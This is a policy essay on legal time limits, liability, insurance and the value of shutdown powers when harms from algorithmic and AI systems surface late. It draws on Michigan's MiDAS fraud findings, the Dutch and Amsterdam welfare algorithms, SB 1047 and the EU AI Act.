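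Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, including new documents compiled from its records. If the company refuses, or if the product lacks logging that the law requires, the court presumes that the product was defective. If proof is excessively difficult, for example because the victim would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system, the victim only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

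Late discovery may weaken this help. A company has to disclose only the evidence it has. If it lawfully deleted its logs after six months, a court might well decide that it had not failed to disclose anything.

Companies also have a defence against liability for harm discovered late if nobody could have found the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not what the company knew, and it covers the whole time the company controlled the product. The developer of a biased score could hardly rely on this defence if a standard audit would have revealed the bias, even if nobody had carried one out. Member states can remove the defence for certain products.

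### Harms outside the Directive

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. Under its recitals, discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial loss do not by themselves justify a claim. This excludes most of the best-documented harms discovered late. Even if the Directive had applied at the time, it would not have covered the Dutch parents' repayments or the students singled out by DUO's score. Some of the parents might have had a claim for mental illness, but they would have had to trace the illness to a defect in the model rather than to the harsh rules.

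According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money. JPMorgan already makes customers bear such losses.

The Directive also excludes open-source software developed outside a business, although a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the result. In the earlier example of the dental clinics, the patients could not use the Directive against the volunteers who maintained the flawed booking library. They could not use it against the supplier of the appointment site either, because the attacker copied their records and did not destroy them.

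Information is not a product under the Directive. An online article with a wrong drug dose would therefore fall outside it, even if AI wrote the article. A chatbot that gives a patient the same wrong dose is harder to classify, because the chatbot is software, which the Directive counts as a product, but its answer is information.

### A score launched in 2020 and exposed in 2033

In January 2020 a hospital buys a program that scores patients for follow-up care. The program scores one group of patients too low, and nobody notices until a newspaper exposes the fault in January 2033. One patient suffers avoidable heart damage in March 2021 and another in March 2031. Both know immediately that they are ill, but neither has reason to suspect the score.

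The table shows each patient's deadline for suing the developer. Where it matters whether the score is a product, the table assumes that courts treat it as one. This was uncertain under the old EU rules and may still be in some American states.

| Law | Patient harmed in 2021 | Patient harmed in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 1985 Directive | January 2030 | January 2030 |
| EU, if the developer substantially modified the score in January 2028 | January 2030 | January 2036 |
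| England, negligence | January 2036 | January 2036 |
| California | January 2035 | January 2035 |
| Indiana | January 2030 | January 2030 |
| Michigan | March 2024 | March 2034 |

The new Directive does not apply to the original program, because the hospital bought it in 2020. Under the 1985 rules, both patients' rights expire ten years after the launch, so the second patient loses her claim 14 months before the score harms her. If the developer substantially modified the program in 2028, the new rules should apply to the modified version. The second patient would then have three years to sue, starting from the newspaper story.

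England has no long-stop for personal injury caused by negligence, so both patients have three years from discovery to bring a claim. They must prove that the developer was careless, which the Directive would not require.

American time limits vary by state. California allows two years from discovery and has no general long-stop for defective products. Indiana bars such claims ten years after delivery, and Texas after 15. In Michigan, the period starts when the wrong is done, even if the victim does not know about it. The first patient therefore loses her claim almost nine years before the newspaper story, while the second still has time because she was harmed more recently.

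A third patient is not injured but pays £3,000 for private treatment in March 2029 after being turned down because of her score. In England and Wales, the *Latent Damage Act 1986* gives her six years from the loss or three years from discovery, whichever ends later. That would give her until January 2036. But the Act also bars claims 15 years after the last negligent act that caused the loss. If that act was the release of the program, she has only until January 2035. She still has until January 2036 if it was a careless decision to keep the program in use in 2029.

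English courts rarely award damages for purely financial loss caused by negligence, which would be a bigger obstacle for her than the time limit. The Act's 15-year limit would not apply if the developer had found the fault and deliberately hidden it.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, the system could find people guilty of fraud without human review. Michigan charged penalties of up to four times the amount overpaid and could seize people's wages and tax refunds.

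The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed. It reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). That comes to about 44,000 reversals, or 70 per cent of the total. In most of the reversed cases, according to the agency, people had received too much money but had not meant to deceive anyone. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that an earlier, smaller review had found 93 per cent of its cases to be wrong.

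Grant Bauserman was one of those falsely accused. In December 2014 the agency told him that he owed $19,910. He appealed the next day, and his former employer confirmed that he had not worked there while receiving benefits. The agency took his tax refunds anyway. He sued in September 2015, and three weeks later the agency withdrew its accusation.

Michigan requires people who sue the state over lost property to give notice within six months. The courts disagreed about when that period began. The trial court counted from the day the agency withdrew its fraud finding, the Court of Appeals from the original fraud notice, and the state's Supreme Court from the first seizure of property. The next table compares the Court of Appeals and Supreme Court approaches for Bauserman and the two men who joined his suit, Teddy Broe and Karl Williams.

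| Plaintiff | Fraud notice | First seizure | Joined suit | Deadline counted from notice | Deadline counted from seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bauserman | 3 December 2014 | 16 June 2015 | 9 September 2015 | 3 June 2015 | 16 December 2015 |
| Broe | 15 July 2014 | May 2015 | 19 October 2015 | 15 January 2015 | November 2015 |
| Williams | 22 June 2012 | 16 May 2014 | 19 October 2015 | 22 December 2012 | 16 November 2014 |

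Under the Court of Appeals' approach, Bauserman's time to sue would have ended 13 days before the state took anything from him. Broe would have lost his claim without knowing he had one, because he had found a new job and no longer checked the online account where the agency sent its notices. The Supreme Court's approach saved both claims but not Williams's.

That approach is still harsh when a faulty system runs for a long time. A suit filed on 9 September 2015 can cover only seizures from 9 March that year onward, although MiDAS had been making findings on its own since October 2013. For anyone whose money the state had seized by early 2015, the six months ran out before the agency stopped the automatic findings. Records obtained in the case suggest that officials should have known about a data problem more than a year before they stopped them, according to Government Technology.

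After the dispute over timing, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people can claim damages from the state for this kind of violation of their constitutional rights. In January 2023 a court approved a $20 million settlement. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Deadline is Monday to return forms in lawsuit against UIA* (2024), claimants had until August 2024 to return their forms, almost nine years after Bauserman sued.

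Michigan has also tried to use its notice rules against people who want only to stop a policy. A Michigan Supreme Court (2025) opinion describes a suit over the denial of workers' compensation to undocumented immigrants. The plaintiff asked for no damages, but the state argued that the plaintiff had sued more than a year too late. If courts accepted that argument for a harmful AI system, victims who discovered the harm late could be unable to get the system switched off or receive compensation.

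### Time limits in the social media trials

The first of California's test trials over social media addiction concerned a young woman known as Kaley, or K.G.M. She began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and sued in 2023 at seventeen, according to the encyclopedia entry *K.G.M. v. Meta et al*. By then, more than a decade had passed since she first used YouTube, one of the products she blamed for her depression and anxiety.

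The Los Angeles County Superior Court's ruling in *P.F., et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc., et al* (2025) lists four main arguments Meta made to stop the case before trial, none of them about timing. Meta invoked a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post, invoked its right to free speech, disputed that its design had caused the harm, and argued that some of its subsidiaries had nothing to do with Instagram. The judge rejected the motion and left the question of cause to the jury.

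Kaley's age probably explains why time limits mattered so little. California generally suspends the limit for injury claims until the victim turns 18 and then allows two years, so she could have waited until she was 20 to sue.

Adults would have to rely on the discovery rule, and courts would have to decide when they should have known about the harm. Publicity helps society detect harm sooner, but it can also start the time limit for victims who are still unaware of it. Kaley's mother first heard about the dangers from *60 Minutes*, long after her daughter had started using the apps, but newspapers had published Facebook's internal research in September 2021. If a court held that this coverage should have alerted every adult user, a two-year limit would have expired in September 2023, even for people who had never seen the coverage.

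In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube liable in a trial over social media addiction (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*). It awarded the plaintiff, Kaley, $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 per cent (Michigan Public, 2026, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*). The companies said they would appeal, and in June a judge refused them a new trial (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre).

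Public authorities have also sued. The day before Kaley's verdict, a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on Meta for misleading consumers about safety and endangering children, according to California Insider. In June a federal court refused to dismiss a similar case brought by a group of state attorneys general (California Attorney General's *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win* (2026)). Such cases can punish a company without requiring thousands of victims to sue in time, but civil penalties alone do not compensate anyone.

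### Insurance for claims that arrive years later

Whether a victim gets paid often depends on the company's insurance. An occurrence policy covers harm that happens while the policy is in force, however late the claim arrives. A claims-made policy covers claims that arrive while it is in force, usually only for harm that happened after an agreed date.

In the hospital example, an occurrence policy from 2021 would still cover the patient harmed that year if she sued in 2033. If the developer had instead bought claims-made cover every year, the claim would fall under the 2033 policy. If the insurer had stopped covering AI in 2032, the developer would have to pay for the injury itself.

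Insurers learned from asbestos how expensive occurrence cover can become. The cancer mesothelioma often appears 20 to 50 years after exposure, so workers claimed on policies that insurers had sold decades earlier without pricing in the disease. The manufacturer Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and a trust took over its asbestos claims. There were so many claims that the trust at times paid as little as 5 per cent of a claim's agreed value. Insurers have since often preferred claims-made cover for risks that may take years to surface.

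Insurers are becoming wary of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. These would not apply to a simple risk score, although some insurers have written broader exclusions. Adding an exclusion to new occurrence policies removes cover only for future harm, whereas adding one to a claims-made policy also removes cover for past harm that nobody has discovered yet.

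The new EU Directive does not require companies to have insurance. It only calls for the European Commission to report, starting in December 2030, on whether such insurance is available.

### Does the threat of late claims make developers careful?

In theory, a developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. The incentive weakens if payment is many years away, because the developer values future costs less, may have gone out of business by then, and may face few victims who can still prove their case. If H is the harm, q the share of it for which victims can successfully claim, s the chance that the developer still exists, r its annual discount rate and t the delay in years, the expected cost today is

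C = H × q × s / (1 + r)ᵗ.

Suppose a fault does €10 million of harm and the claims arrive after 13 years. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, paying for that harm in full would cost the developer the equivalent of €2.9 million today. If the developer has a 5 per cent chance of failing each year, it has a 51 per cent chance of surviving until the claims arrive, which reduces its expected cost to €1.5 million. If victims can successfully claim for only a third of the harm, the expected cost falls to about €500,000. The developer would therefore save money by skipping a €1 million audit that would have prevented all €10 million of harm.

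These numbers are invented, and a large company such as Meta is much less likely to disappear. Reputation also matters, and managers may fear an early discovery even if discovery comes late on average. But the direction of the effect is hard to dispute, and it could be strong for small developers.

Courts can offset some of it. Adding interest of 5 per cent a year from the date of the harm would raise the expected cost in the example to about €930,000. Punitive damages equal to the compensation, as in Kaley's case, would double that to €1.9 million, and the audit would be worth paying for. The Directive provides for compensation but not for punitive damages.

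Compulsory insurance could work better because the developer pays the premium now. An insurer that discounts at 3 per cent and cannot abandon its obligations would expect the same fault to cost about €2.3 million, without interest or punitive damages. It could offer a lower premium to developers that commission an audit. This requires occurrence cover, since an insurer selling a claims-made policy in 2020 would not have to pay claims made in 2033. Insurers would also have to estimate risks that even developers do not understand. If insurers cannot do so, compulsory cover might keep small companies out of the market.

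A compensation fund helps victims when the responsible company no longer exists. The Directive allows member states to set one up, preferably without taxpayer money. A fund does little to deter carelessness if every company contributes the same amount. To deter it, contributions would have to depend on something measurable, such as whether a company monitors its system after release.

Presumptions about defects and causes raise q, the probability that a victim wins. Doubling q from a third to two thirds would also double the expected cost. But if a harm surfaces after 13 years, a ten-year long-stop normally reduces q to zero because the claim has expired, and neither interest nor a presumption changes that. A longer limit for harms with a hidden cause, like the 25 years for slow-developing injuries, would help these victims more, though it would also make insurance more expensive.

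In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault easier to prove under national law, including for some harms that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament in which Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei also discussed the gaps that the withdrawal left.

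The AI Act offers little to people whom a system has already harmed, because its duty of corrective action does not include tracing or compensating them. For discrimination and financial loss, they still depend on national law and its time limits, as the children in the Dutch ruling of November 2026 did.

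## What a shutdown capability is worth when discovery is late

Switching off a harmful AI system achieves less the later people discover the harm. If the system is near the end of its life, shutting it down may achieve almost nothing. But a late shutdown can still prevent a great deal of harm when use of the system is growing, and repair takes much longer if the system keeps harming more people. A shutdown capability is worth most to an operator that finds faults early and can manage without the system.

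### What the law asks for

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the EU AI Act's current rule on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. They must also be able to override or reverse any of its outputs.

The European Commission's *Article 20* requires developers to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the Act. The Commission's *Article 3* defines withdrawal as keeping a system that is still in the supply chain off the market, and recall as getting it back from the organisations that use it or ending its use there. A developer that only withdrew a faulty score would leave its existing customers using it. These duties take effect with the logging rules, in December 2027 or August 2028.

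The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also gives the Commission's AI Office, which supervises some systems directly, only five years to impose fines. For a continuing infringement, that period starts on the day the infringement ends. A company that quietly switched off an unlawful system could start the period before anyone outside the company knew about the harm.

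California came close to requiring a shutdown capability for the largest AI models. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Before training began, the developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and all derivatives under the developer's control. Copies that other people controlled could have kept running.

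Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) warned of a "false sense of security", because the bill ignored smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. He did not discuss late discovery, but the best-documented late harms support his point about size. The Dutch student grant score, for example, was simple enough to work out by hand.

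| Power or duty | Future outputs | Past outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop button | Ends them | No effect |
| Withdrawal | Keeps the system from new customers | No effect |
| Recall | Ends existing customers' use | No effect |
| Full shutdown (SB 1047) | Ends them for copies the developer controls | No effect |
| Reversing an output | No effect | Undoes one decision |

Only the power to reverse an output applies to decisions already made. It helps an overseer who already knows which decision was wrong, but it does not require anyone to look for other wrong decisions.

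### The argument that stopping is worth little

A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. People discover these harms late.
2. By then the system has done most of its damage.
3. Stopping the system undoes none of that damage.
4. The power to stop it is therefore worth little against such harms.

The first premise is true by definition of harms that surface late, and some kinds of harm may inevitably do so. Hilde Weerts, who advised the Dutch human rights institute, told Cursor that one can only really determine discrimination once it has occurred. But an operator doesn't know in advance which harms its system will cause. A shutdown switch also works against faults found within days, so it could be worth having even if it were useless against harms found late.

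The second premise fails when use is growing. If a system harms twice as many people each year as the year before, it will do slightly more harm in the coming year than in all the previous years combined. If it does the same amount of harm each year, most of the harm is in the past only when people discover the fault in the second half of the system's life. The premise holds for the Dutch tax authority's risk model, which the authority had stopped using before anyone publicly traced harm to it.

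Even when most of the damage has already happened, that is a poor reason to keep a harmful system running. The invented housing program had wronged 1,200 people by month 60 and would have wronged another 720 if it had kept running. Stopping it protects the 720 and leaves the 1,200 no worse off. The city has reason to repair the harm to the 1,200 whether or not it stops the program.

The third premise is mostly true, but stopping the program makes repair far more effective. The city can restore 24 allowances a month, so it needs 50 months to clear its backlog once the program is off. If the program stays on and wrongly removes another 20 a month, the backlog shrinks by only four a month, and clearing it takes 25 years. If the city could restore only 20 a month, it would never clear the backlog while the program was running.

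The power to stop an AI system is worth little against a harm discovered late if the system's use is steady or falling, the system has little time left in service, and nobody intends to repair the damage.

### Three views of the switch

Defenders of shutdown rules can argue that a shutdown keeps most of its value when discovery is late, because it works before anyone understands the fault. Correcting a biased score may take months of analysis, but an operator can pause it after a credible complaint and investigate without harming more people. On this view, late discovery is a reason to stop sooner and on weaker evidence.

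Critics worry more that a manager who knows a system can always be switched off might approve it for release after less testing. Suppose a test would catch half of the faults like the one in the housing program. A stop at month 60 prevents 37.5 per cent of the harm, but if there is only an even chance that anyone will have found the fault by then, the expected reduction is about 19 per cent. A city that skipped the test and relied on the switch would be much worse off than one that ran the test.

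The example shows that a shutdown switch is a bad substitute for testing, but the city could have both. Switches could plausibly make managers careless, though there seems to be little direct evidence of it. If they do, the better response would be to require the test as well.

Others would say that the value of a shutdown switch depends on whether the operator has a way to notice the fault, another way to do the work and records of the people affected. The Dutch cases fit this view best. The tax authority could stop its model, but it was not measuring the harm and so had no reason to do so.

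### Collingridge's dilemma

This difficulty predates modern AI. Collingridge (1980) called it the dilemma of control in *The social control of technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know the effects, changing it has become difficult. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the later difficulty to groups that have come to depend on the technology and resist attempts to control it.

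Collingridge recommended decisions that people can reverse, correct or adapt after they learn more, and did not think better forecasts would solve the problem of late discovery. A shutdown capability follows his advice, but the technical part of a shutdown is often the easy part. The Dutch probation services, for example, took seven months to pause their faulty formula, partly because staff needed new working arrangements.

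For many AI systems the dilemma is weaker than it sounds. When the tax authority ran short of reviewers, it dropped its model without much trouble, so the model had remained easy to control for years. The ignorance was also avoidable, since a small audit could have exposed the bias in the student grant score in its first year. A biased score often produces enough evidence within months to reveal the problem, whereas a rare side effect of a new drug may take years of use to appear.

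### The value of keeping a choice open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a separate paper by the economist Claude Henry that year examined a similar problem in decisions about nature, where some choices, such as building on wild land, cannot be undone. Because someone who leaves the land alone can still build later, waiting can be the right choice if better information is on its way, even when building looks slightly better today.

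The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only if the future is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and waiting can provide new information.

Suppose a city is considering a program that would save it €1 million a year for ten years. The program has a 25 per cent chance of containing a hidden fault that would also cause €4 million of harm to residents each year. If the city can never stop the program, it is worth nothing on average, because the expected harm of €1 million a year cancels the savings.

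If the city can stop the program, it avoids a net loss of €3 million for each year that remains when it discovers the fault. The chance of a fault is 25 per cent, so the ability to stop is worth €750,000 for each remaining year. That comes to €6.75 million if the city would discover the fault after one year, €3.75 million after five, €750,000 after nine, and nothing if it would never discover the fault.

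Keeping that ability also costs money. Suppose the city must spend €1 million over the ten years to keep caseworkers trained to take over. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how economists' two ways of treating this cost relate. The quasi-option value measures what learning is worth once the city has kept its choice open, which is €3.75 million if discovery takes five years. The Dixit-Pindyck option value is the net value of keeping the choice open, which is €2.75 million after subtracting the training cost.

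If the harm is discovered after nine years, the shutdown capability has a net value of minus €250,000, and the sceptic is right that the city should not pay for it. The break-even point is about eight years and eight months. That figure depends on the invented numbers, but a real operator could use the same calculation to find how late discovery could come before a shutdown capability stopped being worth its cost.

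The example also treats the city's savings and the residents' losses as interchangeable. Residents who would bear the harm might reasonably want a switch even if, by this calculation, it costs the city more than it is worth.

The theory also supports starting small. A full launch and a trial on one file in twenty might both reveal the fault after a year, but the full launch could do €4 million of harm in that time and the trial only €200,000. The city would learn little by postponing the launch if the fault shows only in use.

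### When people depend on the system

So far, the only cost of stopping has been the savings the city gives up. If the city has dismissed its caseworkers, it may also have to hire new ones while residents wait for their money. The next table shows how a one-off cost of stopping would change the value of the city's shutdown switch. It leaves out the cost of keeping staff trained.

| Fault discovered after | No extra cost | €6 million | €12 million |
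|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | €6.75 million | €5.25 million | €3.75 million |
| 5 years | €3.75 million | €2.25 million | €0.75 million |
| 9 years | €0.75 million | Nothing | Nothing |

An entry of "nothing" in the table means that the city would do more damage by stopping the program than by leaving it on for its last year. A court might still order the city to stop it, for example because the program discriminates unlawfully. Stopping also tends to do more damage the longer the program has run, as experienced staff leave and other systems come to rely on its output. The same fault might therefore belong in the first column if it is discovered after one year and in the last column if it is discovered after nine.

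SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure. The AI Act's requirement that a system halt in a safe state partly addresses the same danger, but a benefits system can halt safely in the technical sense while thousands of applications go unprocessed.

An operator often does not need to shut down the whole system. If the Dutch tax authority had learned in 2014 that its model was biased, it could have kept the automatic approvals for low scores and ended the suspensions for high ones. Most families would still have received their money on time. A partial shutdown works only if the operator can separate the helpful outputs from the harmful ones. Even then, automatic approval would favour the same groups that the biased score favoured.

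### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Unlike in the other Dutch cases, Amsterdam looked for bias in its model, Smart Check, before relying on it. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports analysed the model and the city's test results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

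The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly selected people without Dutch citizenship 30 per cent more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one.

The city had also checked its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before deploying a model, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). They showed the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

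To correct the model, the city changed how much weight certain past cases had in its training. In tests, most of the difference between nationalities disappeared. But when the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023, the model now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The rate for women was 22 per cent higher than for men.

In November 2023 the responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project. *Researchworthiness*, the official Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, lists September as the end of its use, so the model was probably already out of use by then. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the model, plus €35,000 on a consultancy. It still had its caseworkers and could return to the old procedure at once. The live trial had lasted a few months, whereas the biased student grant score ran for about eleven years.

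The evidence behind the decision was weaker than it may seem. The city reported on openresearch.amsterdam that the bias analysis was inconclusive and that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false alarms. But Lighthouse Reports found more investigations and hardly any improvement in accuracy.

The trial may have been too small. If about 15 per cent of applicants were wrongly flagged, roughly the rate in the city's earlier data, reliably detecting a difference of 22 per cent between women and men would take about 2,300 women and 2,300 men, nearly three times as many applicants as the trial had. The project's manager wanted about another year of testing, which would probably have supplied enough cases but risked discriminating against several thousand more people. Groot Wassink stopped because nobody could rule out discrimination, which is defensible when the people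 at risk are poor and the old procedure is still available.

Returning to the old procedure did not make the checks fair, though, because the caseworkers' bias remained. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. It also could not compare the two methods directly in the live trial, because the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' selection. If the city had left a random half of the applications to caseworkers, it could have learned whether stopping the model would make matters better or worse.

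### Measures that make a switch more useful

Several measures could raise the value of a shutdown capability. Some bring discovery forward and others make it easier to undo the harm.

| Measure | Most useful for | Does little for |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Common faults that show quickly | Rare or slow harms |
| Permanent comparison group | Gradual effects that no single case reveals | Harms that also reach the comparison group |
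| Scheduled audits | Bias and coding errors | Harms that the auditor does not measure |
| Expiry dates | Old systems that nobody reviews | Harms that leave no evidence by the renewal date |
| Provisional decisions | Payments, fines and refusals | Injuries and lost homes |
| Recall lists | Tracing customers and affected people | Text that anyone can copy |
| Deleting derived models | Faults that later models have learned | Decisions already made |

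Staged release would have limited the damage from the student grant score, whose bias was large enough to show up in a small group. It would not reveal that an app slowly weakens pupils' skills, unless the first stage lasted for years. The early users also need to resemble the later ones, because a program that works well in one wealthy district may fail elsewhere.

A permanent comparison group can catch slower effects, as the experiments with social media feeds suggest. In a benefits office, it could be a random tenth of applications that caseworkers always handle without the score. This would also keep some caseworkers in practice at working without it, which would make it easier to stop using the score. The drawback is that some people will always get the worse procedure, though nobody knows beforehand which one that is.

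Scheduled audits may be the best investment for most operators. Suppose the city in the earlier example audits its program every year, with an 80 per cent chance of finding the fault each time. On average, it would discover the fault after a year and three months instead of five years. If stopping had no extra cost, its switch would be worth almost €6.6 million instead of €3.75 million. Ten audits would pay for themselves if each cost less than about €280,000. Audits with a 30 per cent chance of finding the fault would still raise the value to about €5 million. But the auditor has to look for harm. The yearly audits in SB 1047 would instead have checked whether developers were complying with the law.

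An expiry date makes the operator justify keeping the system. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues discuss such dates in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, but for rules on reporting AI failures, so that the rules keep up with the technology. A three-year limit on the system itself would have made the student finance agency defend its score in 2015, 2018 and 2021. That would have achieved little if the agency had only declared that it knew of no problems. Renewal should therefore depend on a recent audit, and the operator should have a fallback ready in case the system fails the audit.

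Making decisions provisional reduces the harm that remains after a late shutdown. The Dutch tax authority could have kept paying families selected for review until an official found a fault in their claims, and postponed collecting any debt until they had a chance to appeal. It would have paid some people who were not entitled to the money and never recovered all of it. But families who lose their income may lose their homes before anyone corrects the mistake, so the cost seems justified. A decision cannot remain provisional for ten years, however, because people eventually need to know that a payment is theirs to keep.

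Recall lists help once someone has found the fault. A developer needs to know which organisations use its system, and those organisations need decision records to trace the people affected. Gailmard and colleagues point out that several US agencies, including the regulators of medicines and cars, already have recall powers that can extend to AI, but these agencies often lack information about where harm is occurring. The car regulator requires makers of automated driving systems to report crashes within a day, which allows quick recalls. Such reporting would not have exposed a biased benefits score, because no one would have had an event to report.

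Deleting derived models matters when a faulty system's successors have been trained on its outputs. A bank might retire a biased credit score but train the replacement on the old score's decisions, so that the new one learns the same bias. Deleting the replacement and training a new model on corrected data would stop the bias from passing to later models. Operators would have to record which data they used to train each model, and a developer could not delete copies that other people had already downloaded. Someone would still have to reopen the cases of applicants whom either score had wrongly refused.
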